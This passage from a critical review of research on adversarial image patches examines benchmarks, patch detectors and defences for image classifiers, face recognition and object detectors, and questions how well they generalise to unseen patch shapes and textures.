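Results varied widely around the average within some groups. Among the models trained to resist corruptions such as blur, one model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 19.1%, while another's fell only from 76.9% to 63.2%. Pintor and colleagues concluded that this kind of training does not generally help against patches. The most accurate of the 15 models, trained on a very large collection of images, fell only from 83.8% to 77.4% accuracy.

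The group also pasted randomly generated patches onto the photographs. A model's accuracy on clean images very closely predicted its accuracy on images with these patches. It predicted accuracy less reliably for the optimised patches, mainly because the models trained on faint noise did better than expected from their clean accuracy.

In the version published in 2023, Pintor and colleagues added a test with printed patches. They took 90 photographs, placing each patch in three ways on or beside a joystick, a sandal and a lemon. On the three networks used to make the patches, the target label ranked first in 23% of the photographs, about half the rate on screen. But the accuracy of the networks with ordinary training fell from 64% to 26%, a larger drop than on screen. Three objects are too few to explain the difference, and results varied widely. One of the models trained on more data labelled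 every photograph correctly.

### Errors without the target label

The models trained on faint noise lost 14.5 percentage points of accuracy, but gave the target label for only 0.4% of images. Pintor and colleagues describe this loss as similar to that of the networks with ordinary training. It was considerable, but smaller than the average loss of 23.6 points for those networks.

Hiding part of an object can be enough to make a classifier mislabel it, as the PatchAttack experiments suggested, but a patch that forces a chosen label must also contain features the classifier associates with that label.

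The ten patches contain patterns that AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet associate with particular objects, such as a banana or a sock. Other networks with ordinary training seem to share some of these associations, which would explain why the target label so often reached their top ten. Training on faint noise probably removes many of them, because the network is trained to give the right label even when the noise contains patterns that suggest a wrong one. The banana patch then pushes the network much less towards the label "banana", but it is still a large square that interferes with classification.

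Pintor and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the low top-ten rate of 4.1%. It also fits the finding by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen that networks trained on faint noise classify images by shape more often than standard networks do.

Despite the low rate, an attacker can force a chosen label on such a network. PatchAttack did so for 94.6% of photographs on the denoising network described earlier. It used squares with more than twice the area of an ImageNet-Patch square and adapted them to each photograph, whereas the 0.4% rate is for ten fixed patches made for three other networks.

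In these models, training against faint noise gave less protection against patches than against the noise itself. Pintor and colleagues therefore warned that defences were becoming too specialised for the benchmarks of the time, and recommended testing each defence against several kinds of attack.

### Transfer and the worst case

Tests with fixed patches measure only transfer, meaning how well an attack made for some models works on another. The strongest patch someone could make for the tested model can be far more effective, as tests on vision transformers show.

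In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal tested the ten patches on ten classifiers. The three used to optimise the patches did badly again, with AlexNet's accuracy falling from 64.6% to 8.4%. But accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-Tiny, both vision transformers. Each gave the target label for less than 1% of the images.

CamoPatch, using a smaller square adapted to each photograph, left a ViT-B/16 correct on only 8% of the photographs it had originally labelled correctly, even though ViT-B/16 seems almost immune to patches on the figures above. A large loss of accuracy on ImageNet-Patch therefore shows a real weakness, but a model that loses little may still be vulnerable to a patch made for it.

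Using fixed patches can also distort a ranking of models. The ten patches were made using three convolutional networks, so a similar network may do worse than a transformer because it responds to the same patterns, even if the two are equally vulnerable to patches made specifically for each.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the model itself would give a more accurate result, and present ImageNet-Patch as a quick first check for promising defences. They also note that it covers only ten target labels and one attack method, though others could extend it. For object detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) similarly criticises existing patch collections and uses white-box attacks to look for the worst case.

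### The same patches in thousands of positions

The result depends on where the patch goes, even with a fixed patch and a fixed classifier. ImageNet-Patch places its patches at random positions away from the edges of the image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) instead moves the patches across each photograph in steps of two pixels, at three sizes.

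The table gives their results for ResNet-50 with the patches targeting "plate" and "electric guitar". They included only photographs that the network labelled correctly without a patch, and counted any wrong label as a success. "Best position" means that at least one position caused an error.

| Patch size | Share of image | Plate, random position | Plate, best position | Guitar, random position | Guitar, best position |
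|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 39% | 84% | 32% | 94% |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 79% | 19% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | – | 69% | – | 71% |

At full size, the plate patch was stronger when placed at random and the guitar patch was stronger when placed in the best position, so their ranking depends on whether the attacker can choose the position.

The figures for the best position are hard to interpret, because the attacker gets thousands of attempts at each photograph. Kimhi and colleagues did not test plain squares in the same positions, so it is unclear how much the adversarial pattern contributed. A patch shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels can keep little of its original texture, but succeeded on about 70% of photographs. For many photographs, almost any small square in the right place might be enough, much as larger grey rectangles were in the PatchAttack experiments.

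The search was also less complete than the term "spatially exhaustive" suggests. The 50,000 photographs, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions make about 18.8 billion combinations. Kimhi and colleagues report running between 100 and 150 million, less than 1% of the total.

They also tried a way of choosing a position that takes less computation and needs no access to the classifier. A segmentation model identifies the area most likely to belong to an object, and the program puts the patch there. For the full-sized plate patch, this raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, and on a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise from 36% to 39%. Some of the gain may come from the patch covering the object. The search achieved 84% on the ordinary ResNet-50, so an attacker apparently needs the classifier's outputs to find the most damaging position.

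### Detectors trained on one patch

A public set of patches is also convenient for training a patch detector, which can flag an attack even if the classifier remains vulnerable. In *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection* (2023), Ojaswee and Agarwal tested whether a detector trained on one ImageNet-Patch square would recognise the other nine.

They took 2,000 clean ImageNet photographs and made ten copies of each, each with a different patch. They then fine-tuned four image-classification networks to detect whether an image contained a patch. For each network, they trained ten detectors, each on clean photographs and photographs with one of the patches, and tested every detector on all ten patches. They also tested detectors on 2,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes not used in training, and on copies with the patches added.

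The table summarises their results. Each average covers all ten detectors for a network. The spread is the standard deviation of one detector's accuracy across the ten test patches, and the table gives its lowest and highest values.

| Network | Average on ImageNet | Lowest and highest detector | Spread across test patches | Average on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 78.2% | 70.9% and 84.1% | 5.9 to 10.2 points | 71.6% |
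| VGG16 | 75.2% | 67.4% and 80.6% | 10.1 to 20.3 points | 73.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.8% | 65.5% and 80.6% | 11.0 to 17.8 points | 70.2% |
| NASMobileNet | 70.6% | 68.1% and 72.6% | 2.1 to 4.7 points | – |

If a test contains equal numbers of clean and patched images, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The averages in the table include the patch the detector was trained on. If a detector recognises that patch perfectly, its average on the other nine is two or three points lower than the figure shown.

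The averages include some very poor results. The VGG16 detector trained on the banana patch averaged 80.6% accuracy, with a spread of 20.3 points. Since no result can exceed 100%, a spread that large means the detector scored about 60% or lower on at least one patch. The protection it offers therefore depends heavily on which patch is used.

Ojaswee and Agarwal report significantly lower accuracy on the COCO photographs, but only Xception's accuracy fell much, by 6.6 points. VGG16's fell by 1.5 points and MobileNetV2's by 0.6 points. They also describe VGG16 as the most effective network against unseen patches, although Xception had the higher average on ImageNet.

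NASMobileNet, whose design came from an automated search, had the most consistent results, with accuracy only 3% lower on unseen patches than on seen ones. However, its accuracy on seen patches was already at least 17.4% lower than that of the other networks, which left less room for a further drop.

The related paper *Benchmarking Image Classifiers for Physical Out-of-Distribution Examples Detection* (Ojaswee, Agarwal and Ratha, 2023) also concluded that unseen patches are hard to defend against.

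### A simple classifier on top of a large network

Kumar and Agarwal tried a different kind of detector in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They extracted features from each image with VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT), then trained a much simpler classifier on those features to separate clean images from patched ones.

These simple classifiers included AdaBoost, which combines many basic rules in a weighted vote, and a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The paper calls the linear classifier SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train it. The researchers also tried logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines, all with the default settings of a standard software library.

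They used 2,000 clean photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, along with 20,000 patched images from each collection. They trained on 60% of the images and tested on the rest. In the seen tests, they tested the detector on new photographs containing the patch it was trained on. In the unseen tests, they trained it on one patch and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for each of the ten.

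| Detector | Seen, COCO | Seen, ImageNet | Unseen, COCO | Unseen, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 features, AdaBoost | 99.3% | 99.0% | – | – |
| VGG16 features, linear classifier | 97.8% | 97.9% | 71.2% | 69.3% |
| ViT features, linear classifier | 96.8% | 96.5% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

AdaBoost with VGG16 features was nearly perfect on seen patches, but AdaBoost and random forests lost the most accuracy on unseen ones. The best detector for unseen patches used ViT features and the linear classifier, so a defender who chose by accuracy on seen patches would have picked the wrong one. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such high scores can give "a false sense of security".

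An accuracy of 76.9% also means that the detector missed many unseen patches. With seen patches, its accuracy on ImageNet was 96.5%, so even if it found every patch, it must have recognised at least 93% of the clean photographs as clean. Its answers for clean photographs do not depend on which patch the other photographs contain. If it did equally well on clean photographs in the unseen tests, it found at most 61% of the unseen patches. If it made no mistakes on clean photographs, it found only 54%.

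The best detector probably missed 39% to 46% of the images with unseen patches on ImageNet, and 34% to 40% on COCO. These estimates assume that each test had equal numbers of clean and patched images, as the data split suggests.

Kumar and Agarwal compared their detector with networks from the 2023 work, which they fine-tuned again. Their detector had a higher average in every comparison except the one with MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, where its average was lower but its results were more consistent. In the 2023 tests, Xception averaged 78.2% on ImageNet, or about 76% excluding the training patch, so the newer detector may be little better than that network. The comparison did not include the more elaborate detector from *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2025), which they had designed to handle unseen patches.

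### The choice of training patch

The best detector's accuracy depended heavily on which patch Kumar and Agarwal used to train it. On COCO, with the same training method and number of images, the detector averaged 86% on the other nine patches when trained on the cornet patch, but only 73% when trained on the soap dispenser patch.

The two studies disagree about which patch makes the best training example. The table combines their ImageNet results, assuming that both number the patches in the original order. The figures for the fine-tuned networks include the training patch, while those for the linear classifiers do not.

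| Training patch | Fine-tuned Xception | Fine-tuned VGG16 | VGG16 features, linear | ViT features, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap dispenser | 81.5% | 80.4% | 73% | 73% |
| Cornet | 75.2% | 71.9% | 74% | 82% |
| Plate | 82.4% | 80.5% | 63% | 74% |
| Banana | 76.4% | 80.6% | 57% | 81% |
| Cup | 84.1% | 73.2% | 73% | 84% |
| Typewriter keyboard | 70.9% | 67.4% | 65% | 75% |
| Electric guitar | 73.0% | 69.5% | 74% | 75% |
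| Hair spray | 78.5% | 72.3% | 73% | 76% |
| Sock | 81.9% | 77.0% | 68% | 76% |
| Cellular phone | 78.3% | 79.7% | 73% | 73% |

A good training patch for one detector may be a poor one for another. The banana patch was the best training example for the fine-tuned VGG16 and the worst for the linear classifier on VGG16 features. The soap dispenser patch was among the best for both fine-tuned networks but tied for worst when the detector used ViT features. The cup patch was best for Xception and ViT but middling for the fine-tuned VGG16.

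This also makes a single test unreliable. A researcher who trained the ViT detector on the cup patch would report 84% on unseen patches, while one who chose the cellular phone patch would report 73%. Testing every patch in turn, as both studies did, avoids this problem, but only for the ten patches in the set.

### Ordinary augmentation and added noise

Augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, is a standard way to prepare a model for new conditions. Kumar and Agarwal compared their method with three forms of augmentation, using the ViT features with the linear classifier. They apparently trained on the cup patch, which explains why the accuracies are higher than the averages given above.

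| Training method | Unseen patches | Unseen patches with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random combinations of standard alterations) | 86% | 78% |
| Cutout (hiding random squares) | 83% | 81% |
| Strong changes of colour and geometry | 86% | 81% |
| Kumar and Agarwal's method | 85% | 80% |

Augmentation with strong changes of colour and geometry beat Kumar and Agarwal's method by one point in both tests, although they write that no form of augmentation consistently did better. Such small differences could be due to chance, so ordinary augmentation probably worked about as well as their method. They also credit a special training objective for the method's performance, but the detector they describe is a standard linear classifier with default settings.

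Kumar and Agarwal also trained a detector with random noise. They report that accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.8% and conclude that the noise did not help. However, the higher figure seems to come from test images without noise, and the lower one from images with it. The detector trained without noise also scored about 80% on noisy images, so training with noise may have made almost no difference.

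Kumar and Agarwal added noise to the test images because cameras often produce it. The best detector lost five to six points on unseen patches when the images were noisy. The noise harmed the classifiers that the patches were meant to fool much more. ResNet-50, for example, correctly classified 60.9% of images with a patch, but only 12% to 20% of images with both a patch and noise. The accuracy table has no column for noise alone, so it does not show how much of this loss came from the noise itself.

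The figures for the target label are more informative. ResNet-50 predicted the target label for 7.0% of patched images without noise and 28% to 30% with noise. There is no obvious reason why random noise alone would favour the ten target labels, so the noise probably made the patches more effective, perhaps by obscuring the object.

### Ten textures, one outline

All ten patches are opaque squares of the same size, and Pintor and colleagues computed them with the same method on the same three networks. They differ only in texture and target label, though both studies of detectors describe them as having different styles. An "unseen" patch in these tests is therefore another square from the same set, a much smaller change than a round sticker, a flower or a free-form patch would be.

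When detectors trained on one patch were tested on the other nine, accuracy fell by about 17 to 29 points for the linear classifiers in the table. A detector that had learned to look for the straight edges and corners of a pasted square should have recognised all ten almost equally well. The detectors must therefore have relied largely on the texture of the training patch, or on the way the network responded to that texture.

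A new outline might therefore matter less to these detectors than a new texture. But they may also have learned edge or size cues that helped them detect unseen squares and would be useless against a round patch. Their accuracy on unseen squares could therefore overstate their accuracy on patches in general. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to test the same texture in squares, circles and triangles of equal area, then repeat the test with a new texture in each outline.

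The tests also don't show whether the detectors recognise adversarial patterns or anything pasted into a photograph. None of the clean images contained a harmless pasted square, such as a picture of a real banana on a plain background. A detector that flagged every pasted picture could do well in these tests but would raise many false alarms in a street full of posters and stickers.

Both studies also used patches that were fixed before any detector was trained. Their results for unseen patches therefore describe an attacker who does not know about the detector, and an adaptive attack might evade it much more often.

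## Does training on more kinds of patch make defences stronger?

Patch detectors trained on one ImageNet-Patch square missed many of the other nine, so an obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of patch. Researchers have tried varying the patches' outlines and textures, and the attacks that produce them. Most of the evidence comes from face recognition and object detection rather than ordinary image classifiers.

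### Defences designed around one shape

Some designers fix the patch's shape in advance. Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, describe a defence of this kind for image classifiers. Like Digital Watermarking, it starts from the pixels that most influence the label, but it also tests whether they belong to a patch:

1. Compute a saliency map, smooth it, and draw a square box around its highest point. The box is 102 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 image, about 20% of the area.
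2. Paste the contents of the box into two other photographs, in the places that matter least to their labels.
3. If the classifier gives both photographs the label it gave the original image, treat the contents as a patch. A universal patch brings its target label with it, while a piece of an ordinary object usually does not.
4. Black out the box, fill the gap with an image generator, and classify the result. If the label stays the same, treat the alarm as false.

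On ImageNet, the attackers used targeted square patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. Jujutsu detected 96.9% of the successful attacks and restored the correct label in 77.5% of them. It raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean images.

A square patch covering 7% of the image is about 59 pixels wide, so it fits inside the box even if the highest point of the map is 21 pixels from the patch's centre. The researchers also tried rectangular patches of 36 by 96 pixels, which have almost the same area. These fit only if the highest point is within three pixels of the middle of the patch's length, so the researchers switched to a rectangular box with sides in a ratio of six to four, which allows an error of about 13 pixels. With this box, Jujutsu detected 98.4% of the attacks on ImageNet and restored the correct label in 75.4%.

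Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the defender knows the patch's shape. The same rectangle turned on its end would be taller than the new box. They do not report how the square box did against rectangles, so it is unclear how much a wrong guess would weaken the defence. The effect may be small, because covering only 75% of the suspicious pixels removed the target label in over 99.9% of attacks with square patches. They suggest trying boxes of several shapes and raising the alarm if any contains a patch, though each extra box adds another chance of a false alarm.

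*Segment and Complete* (2021) presents a defence for object detectors. A neural network called a segmenter marks the pixels likely to belong to a patch. Its output may have gaps, so the next step completes the shape. This step is guaranteed to remove the whole patch if the segmenter's output is close enough to the true mask in Hamming distance, the number of pixels where two masks differ.

If the patch is a square of 50 by 50 pixels, and the segmenter misses 200 of its pixels and wrongly marks 100 others, the segmenter's output differs from the true patch by 300 pixels. A program that removes every square differing from the output by at most 300 pixels must therefore remove the real patch. This reasoning depends on the patch being a square.

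The paper reports that the defence also works well on unseen shapes, but tests on faces suggest a weakness. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) put adversarial glasses on simulated faces. The defence's completion step extended the marked area into a larger square, which could hide the eyes and nose as well as the glasses. The researchers also tested PatchZero, which used the same segmenter without completing a square. The table gives the share of attacks that stopped the face-recognition model from recognising the wearer.

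| Defence | Patches used to train the segmenter | Ordinary optimised patch | Patch made with an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | random noise | 73.2% | 92.8% |
| Segment and Complete | adversarial | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| PatchZero | random noise | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| PatchZero | adversarial | 6.2% | 14.3% |

Training PatchZero on adversarial patches made generated patches much less successful, even though the training patches came from a different method. The same training helped Segment and Complete much less, presumably because a better segmenter is of little use if the next step covers half the face.

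### Training on random outlines

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, also defended face recognition with a segmenter, but trained it on patches with many different shapes. To make a shape, their program draws a random number for every frequency in an image and shrinks the numbers for high frequencies, which carry fine detail. It then converts the result into a greyscale image and keeps the brightest 2% to 30% of the pixels. These form irregular blobs, often in several pieces or with holes. An attack fills each blob with an adversarial pattern, and the segmenter learns to find the resulting patch.

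The researchers also trained the face-recognition model on faces partly hidden by such blobs, so that it could still recognise faces after the defence blacked out a patch. They tested the system on a model that matches each face to one of 100 people, much as an image classifier assigns an image to a class. The table gives accuracy when the attacker did not know about the defence.

| Defence | No patch | Glasses | Sticker | Respirator mask | Random rectangles | Random blobs |
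|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 5.5% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 87.6% | 47.3% | 60.8% | 13.4% | 54.9% | 22.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 92.7% | 5.2% | 63.2% | 0.4% | 49.3% | 12.1% |
| Segment and Complete | 93.0% | 30.8% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 89.0% | 21.8% |
| RADAP's segmenter | 94.0% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% | 92.1% | 78.9% |

Segment and Complete did well against compact patches and badly against glasses and blobs. RADAP's segmenter did well against all of them, but the same program generated the random blobs and the training masks, so the blobs were new examples of a kind of shape already used in training. The glasses, stickers and respirator masks are the better test of unseen shapes.

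It is tempting to credit the varied outlines for these results, but the researchers had also changed the loss used to train the segmenter. Under the new loss, a mistake on a pixel counts

e^(β‖∇M‖)

times as much as usual, where ∇M measures how sharply the true mask changes at that pixel and β is 1. Inside the patch the mask is constant, so the weight is 1. At a straight vertical edge, the paper's formula gives a value of 4 for ‖∇M‖, and a mistake counts about 55 times as much.

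The researchers tested the two changes separately, training some segmenters on patches with rectangular masks only.

| Training masks | Loss | Sticker | Respirator mask | Random rectangles | Random blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | ordinary | 92.5% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 65.9% |
| Varied | ordinary | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.1% | 78.8% |
| Rectangles | edge-weighted | 92.5% | 87.3% | 92.1% | 77.6% |
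| Varied | edge-weighted | 92.6% | 87.5% | 92.1% | 78.9% |

Training on varied masks raised accuracy on blobs by 12.9 points with the ordinary loss, but by only 1.3 points with the edge-weighted loss. The choice of training masks hardly affected accuracy on stickers and respirator masks. Varied masks may have helped more with glasses, where one of the segmenters trained on rectangles gave an accuracy of 78.6% and both of those trained on varied masks gave over 91%.

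A segmenter trained only on rectangles can therefore learn a good deal about other outlines if its training makes it attend to edges. This fits the suspicion that detectors trained on squares learn texture more than outline. However, the same attack produced all the patches in the comparison, so they had similar textures. Liu and colleagues separately tried three other attack methods against the full segmenter, and accuracy on glasses stayed between 90.0% and 91.7%.

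### From rectangles to ellipses and diamonds

Embodied Active Defense uses a movable camera. One network combines the views taken so far into a prediction, and another chooses where to turn the camera next, for up to four views. Wu and colleagues trained both networks with patches in which every pixel had a random colour, so the training included no adversarial patterns. They reasoned that random patches would stop the system from specialising in one kind of attack.

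The object-detection version was trained with rectangular patches and tested on ellipses and diamonds of the same area, attached to simulated cars. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the right objects and makes fewer false detections. The figure for each shape is an average over three attack methods.

| Defence | No patch | Rectangle | Ellipse | Diamond |
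|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 49.5 | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| Segment and Complete | 63.4 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 64.7 | 60.3 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| Embodied Active Defense | 75.9 | 63.6 | 70.3 | 71.7 |

Embodied Active Defense's high scores on ellipses and diamonds are weaker evidence that it generalises to new shapes than Wu and colleagues suggest, because those shapes also did less damage than rectangles to the undefended detector. That detector lost 13.9 points to rectangles, 7.0 to ellipses and 4.2 to diamonds. Embodied Active Defense lost nearly as much from its own score without a patch, dropping 12.3, 5.6 and 4.2 points. Most of its lead over the undefended detector was already there without a patch, probably because a car is easier to detect from several views than from one.

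Changing the patch's outline did not break the defence, but the results do not show that it would withstand a new shape that is harder to defend against than a rectangle. Local Gradient Smoothing, which needs no training and assumes nothing about the patch's outline, lost only 4.4 points to rectangles and almost nothing to the other shapes, though the attacks did not account for the filter.

### Training the classifier itself

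In adversarial training, the defender attacks a model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. For patches, the aim is to

choose θ to minimise E[ max over P and l of L( f_θ( A(P, x, l) ), y ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and the other letters have the same meanings as before. The inner part searches for the patch P and location l that do the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The search must start again as the weights change, which makes the method expensive.

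Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers on images with rectangular patches, optimising each patch's colours while moving it around the image to find a damaging position. They reported that this made classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs much more robust, without the loss of accuracy on clean images that training on faint noise usually causes.

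Universal patches are harder to train against because they take longer to compute. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) addresses this by keeping each patch from one training step to the next, using it as the starting point for the next attack and improving it as the model changes. The method maintains a set of patches with different step sizes, so that the model doesn't train against a single pattern. Large steps produce very different patterns, and small steps refine existing ones. Because the set changes throughout training, the model cannot memorise it.

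*IPG* (2025) tries to make patches more general by changing the images used to create them. It argues that a patch optimised on a whole dataset at once comes to depend on those images and to exploit particular weaknesses of the model. Its program instead updates the same patch on one random batch after another.

Training on more kinds of patch can also make each kind harder to resist. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten-class ImageNette dataset against patches covering 7% of the image. Robust accuracy was 92.3% with patches for one target label, 84.5% with three and 79.0% with five. The false-positive rate on clean images rose from 20.2% to 27.1%. Rao and colleagues, by contrast, reported that training on smaller images did no harm.

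The comparison does not show whether the benefits of more varied training outweigh its drawbacks. Chen and colleagues added each new label to both the training and the test, so the task became harder as the training became more varied. They did not check whether a classifier trained on five labels would be better at resisting a sixth label than a classifier trained on one.

In tests on faces, defences trained on one patch shape have worked poorly against others. Defense against Occlusion Attacks, an earlier form of adversarial training that is now a common baseline, uses rectangles. In the RADAP experiments, a model trained this way was correct on 30.8% of faces with random rectangles, 3.2% with glasses and 1.2% with respirator masks. The training also lowered accuracy on faces without a patch from 89.4% to 80.1%. The low score on rectangles means that unfamiliar shapes were not the only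 problem.

### A collection of 94 patches

*The Unseen Adversaries* attributes slow progress partly to a shortage of patch datasets. In 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* introduced a much larger dataset for object detectors, the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation dataset (APDE), which contains 94 patches on 94,000 images. The researchers made the patches with 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors, mostly to hide pedestrians.

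Two older collections are much smaller. APRICOT has 60 patches in 1,011 photographs of real scenes, and GAP has 25 patches in 9,266 images. APDE has about 93 times as many images as APRICOT but only about one and a half times as many patches. Its patches include circles, squares, rectangles, dogs and cartoon figures, but the count of 94 mostly reflects combinations of attack method and target model, not 94 different outlines. APRICOT's patches were physically present in front of a camera, an advantage that a larger collection cannot replace by size alone.

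The researchers tested nine defences that have no certificate. Averaged over the attacks and detectors, the patches reduced the average precision for people to 30.7. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised it to about 76, while the Segment and Complete defence raised it to 60.9. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet was best at restoring correct detections.

In an appendix on patch shapes, researchers report that defences differed greatly in how well they handled patches with irregular outlines. They attribute the failures partly to methods that can mark only rectangles and partly to training data with too little variety.

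### Why patch detectors miss naturalistic patches

The defences raised average precision much less against natural-looking patches than against noisy ones. The table shows three defences against five attacks. Two of the attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce natural-looking patches. "Gain" is the rise in average precision after the defence is applied. "Overlap" is the number of pixels in both the real patch and the area marked by the defence, divided by the number in at least one of them.

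| Attack | No defence | Gain, Segment and Complete | Gain, NAPGuard | Gain, NutNet | Overlap, Segment and Complete | Overlap, NAPGuard | Overlap, NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 12.2 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 21.2% | 77.2% | 18.1% |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 18.5 | 40.5 | 38.4 | 20.9% | 65.2% | 20.8% |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 35.8 | 31.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 38.9% |
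| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 1.3% | 35.0% | 13.0% |

The gains are small partly because the naturalistic patches are weak. The object detectors still scored over 70 with no defence, which left less to restore. The overlap between the predicted and actual patch areas is better evidence of whether a defence found the patch. By that measure, Segment and Complete missed the naturalistic patches almost entirely, while NutNet located GNAP patches better than T-SEA ones.

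Earlier researchers had suggested that adversarial patterns lie mainly in the high frequencies, meaning colour changes over very short distances. On this account, natural-looking patches evade defences because their fine detail resembles that of the surroundings. The APDE researchers compared the frequencies in patches from the five attacks and found that natural-looking and noisy patches differed little in the high frequencies.

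They then compared the patches by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how much two sets of images differ. A neural network converts every image into a list of features, and the distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ record how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same average and the same variation have a distance of zero. The noisy patches were close to one another on this measure, and the naturalistic ones were further away. The researchers concluded that defences miss naturalistic patches because their data distribution is different. A network trained mostly on noisy patches has learned what those look like, and a picture of a dog is not much like them.

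This account is plausible for defences that learn from examples, but it is rather general, because FID measures how much two sets differ without identifying which property matters. The comparison covered only five attacks, and the frequency result does not rule out roughness as the reason a particular filter fails. Local Gradient Smoothing is not trained on examples, so the distribution of training patches cannot explain what it misses.

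### What retraining gained

If the defences do poorly because the data is unfamiliar, training them on more varied data should help. The researchers retrained three defences on the 60% of APDE set aside for training. They left out two attack methods, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, to test the defences against unseen patches. The table gives average precision before and after retraining.

| Defence | Five attacks included in training | AdvCloak, left out | AdvTshirt, left out |
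|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 61.0 to 73.9 | 4.2 to 71.3 | 34.3 to 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 to 74.2 | 18.3 to 22.4 | 8.2 to 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 to 85.6 | 52.2 to 73.2 | 50.2 to 70.9 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 15.09 points across 21 results. The average gain was 9.6 points in the 15 results for attacks included in the training data and 28.7 points in the six for attacks left out. The larger gain is encouraging because it concerns unseen patches, but it is uneven. Segment and Complete gained 67.1 points on AdvCloak, and Ad-YOLO gained only 4.1.

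After retraining, NAPGuard's scores on the two naturalistic attacks rose from 79.0 and 71.4 to 85.4 and 85.7, which supports the explanation based on unfamiliar data. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, because the retrained defences also had many more images, taken from the same pedestrian scenes as the test. According to an appendix, APDE improves defences more than the older collections do, but the collections also differ in size. A cleaner experiment would compare training on 56,400 images that use five different patches with training on 56,400 images that use 50.

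Rankings from one collection may not hold for attacks outside it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested defences for the object detector Faster R-CNN against two physical texture-based attacks. The figures are average precision.

| Defence | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 0.4 | 98.8 |
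| Segment and Complete | 60.8 | 5.9 |
| NAPGuard | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Jedi | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| Spectral decomposition | 85.9 | 19.0 |

Local Gradient Smoothing failed completely against one texture but removed almost all of the other's effect. NAPGuard, one of the three best defences in the APDE tests, failed against both. Jedi, which looks for areas with unusually high entropy, or disorder, came seventh of nine in the APDE tests but was the only defence in this table to do well against both textures. A single average over "texture attacks" would hide these differences.

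A defence that combined spectral decomposition with adversarial training had an average precision of at least 89.6 against several naturalistic patches. Combining these methods may be more promising than training on more kinds of patch, because they work in different ways.

### Looking up patches in a database

Kazoom and colleagues use a varied collection without training on it. They store known patches in a database and give the most relevant ones to a vision-language model as examples. The method, called retrieval-augmented generation, works like this:

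1. Paste patches from several sources onto ordinary photographs, at random positions and sizes.
2. Divide each photograph into a grid of five by five cells. Use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to convert each patch, and each cell that overlaps one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Store the results.
3. Divide a new image into cells in the same way and compare each cell's embedding with those in the database.
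4. Select the cells that are similar enough, and retrieve the closest patches and attacked images.
5. Show these examples and the new image to the vision-language model, and ask whether the image contains an adversarial patch.

The comparison uses cosine similarity:

S = (E₁ · E₂) / (‖E₁‖ ‖E₂‖)

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.8. That is above the threshold of 0.77, so the program would select the cell. The similarity between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.6, which is too low for a match.

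The database held 3,500 pairs of patches and images, covering the realistic, round, square and triangular patches described earlier. For image classifiers, the group used 400 images from ImageNet-Patch, half of them clean. Overall accuracy reached 98% with Gemini 2.0 and 95% with UI-TARS-72B-DPO, the best open model tested. Checking an image with Gemini took 2.25 seconds.

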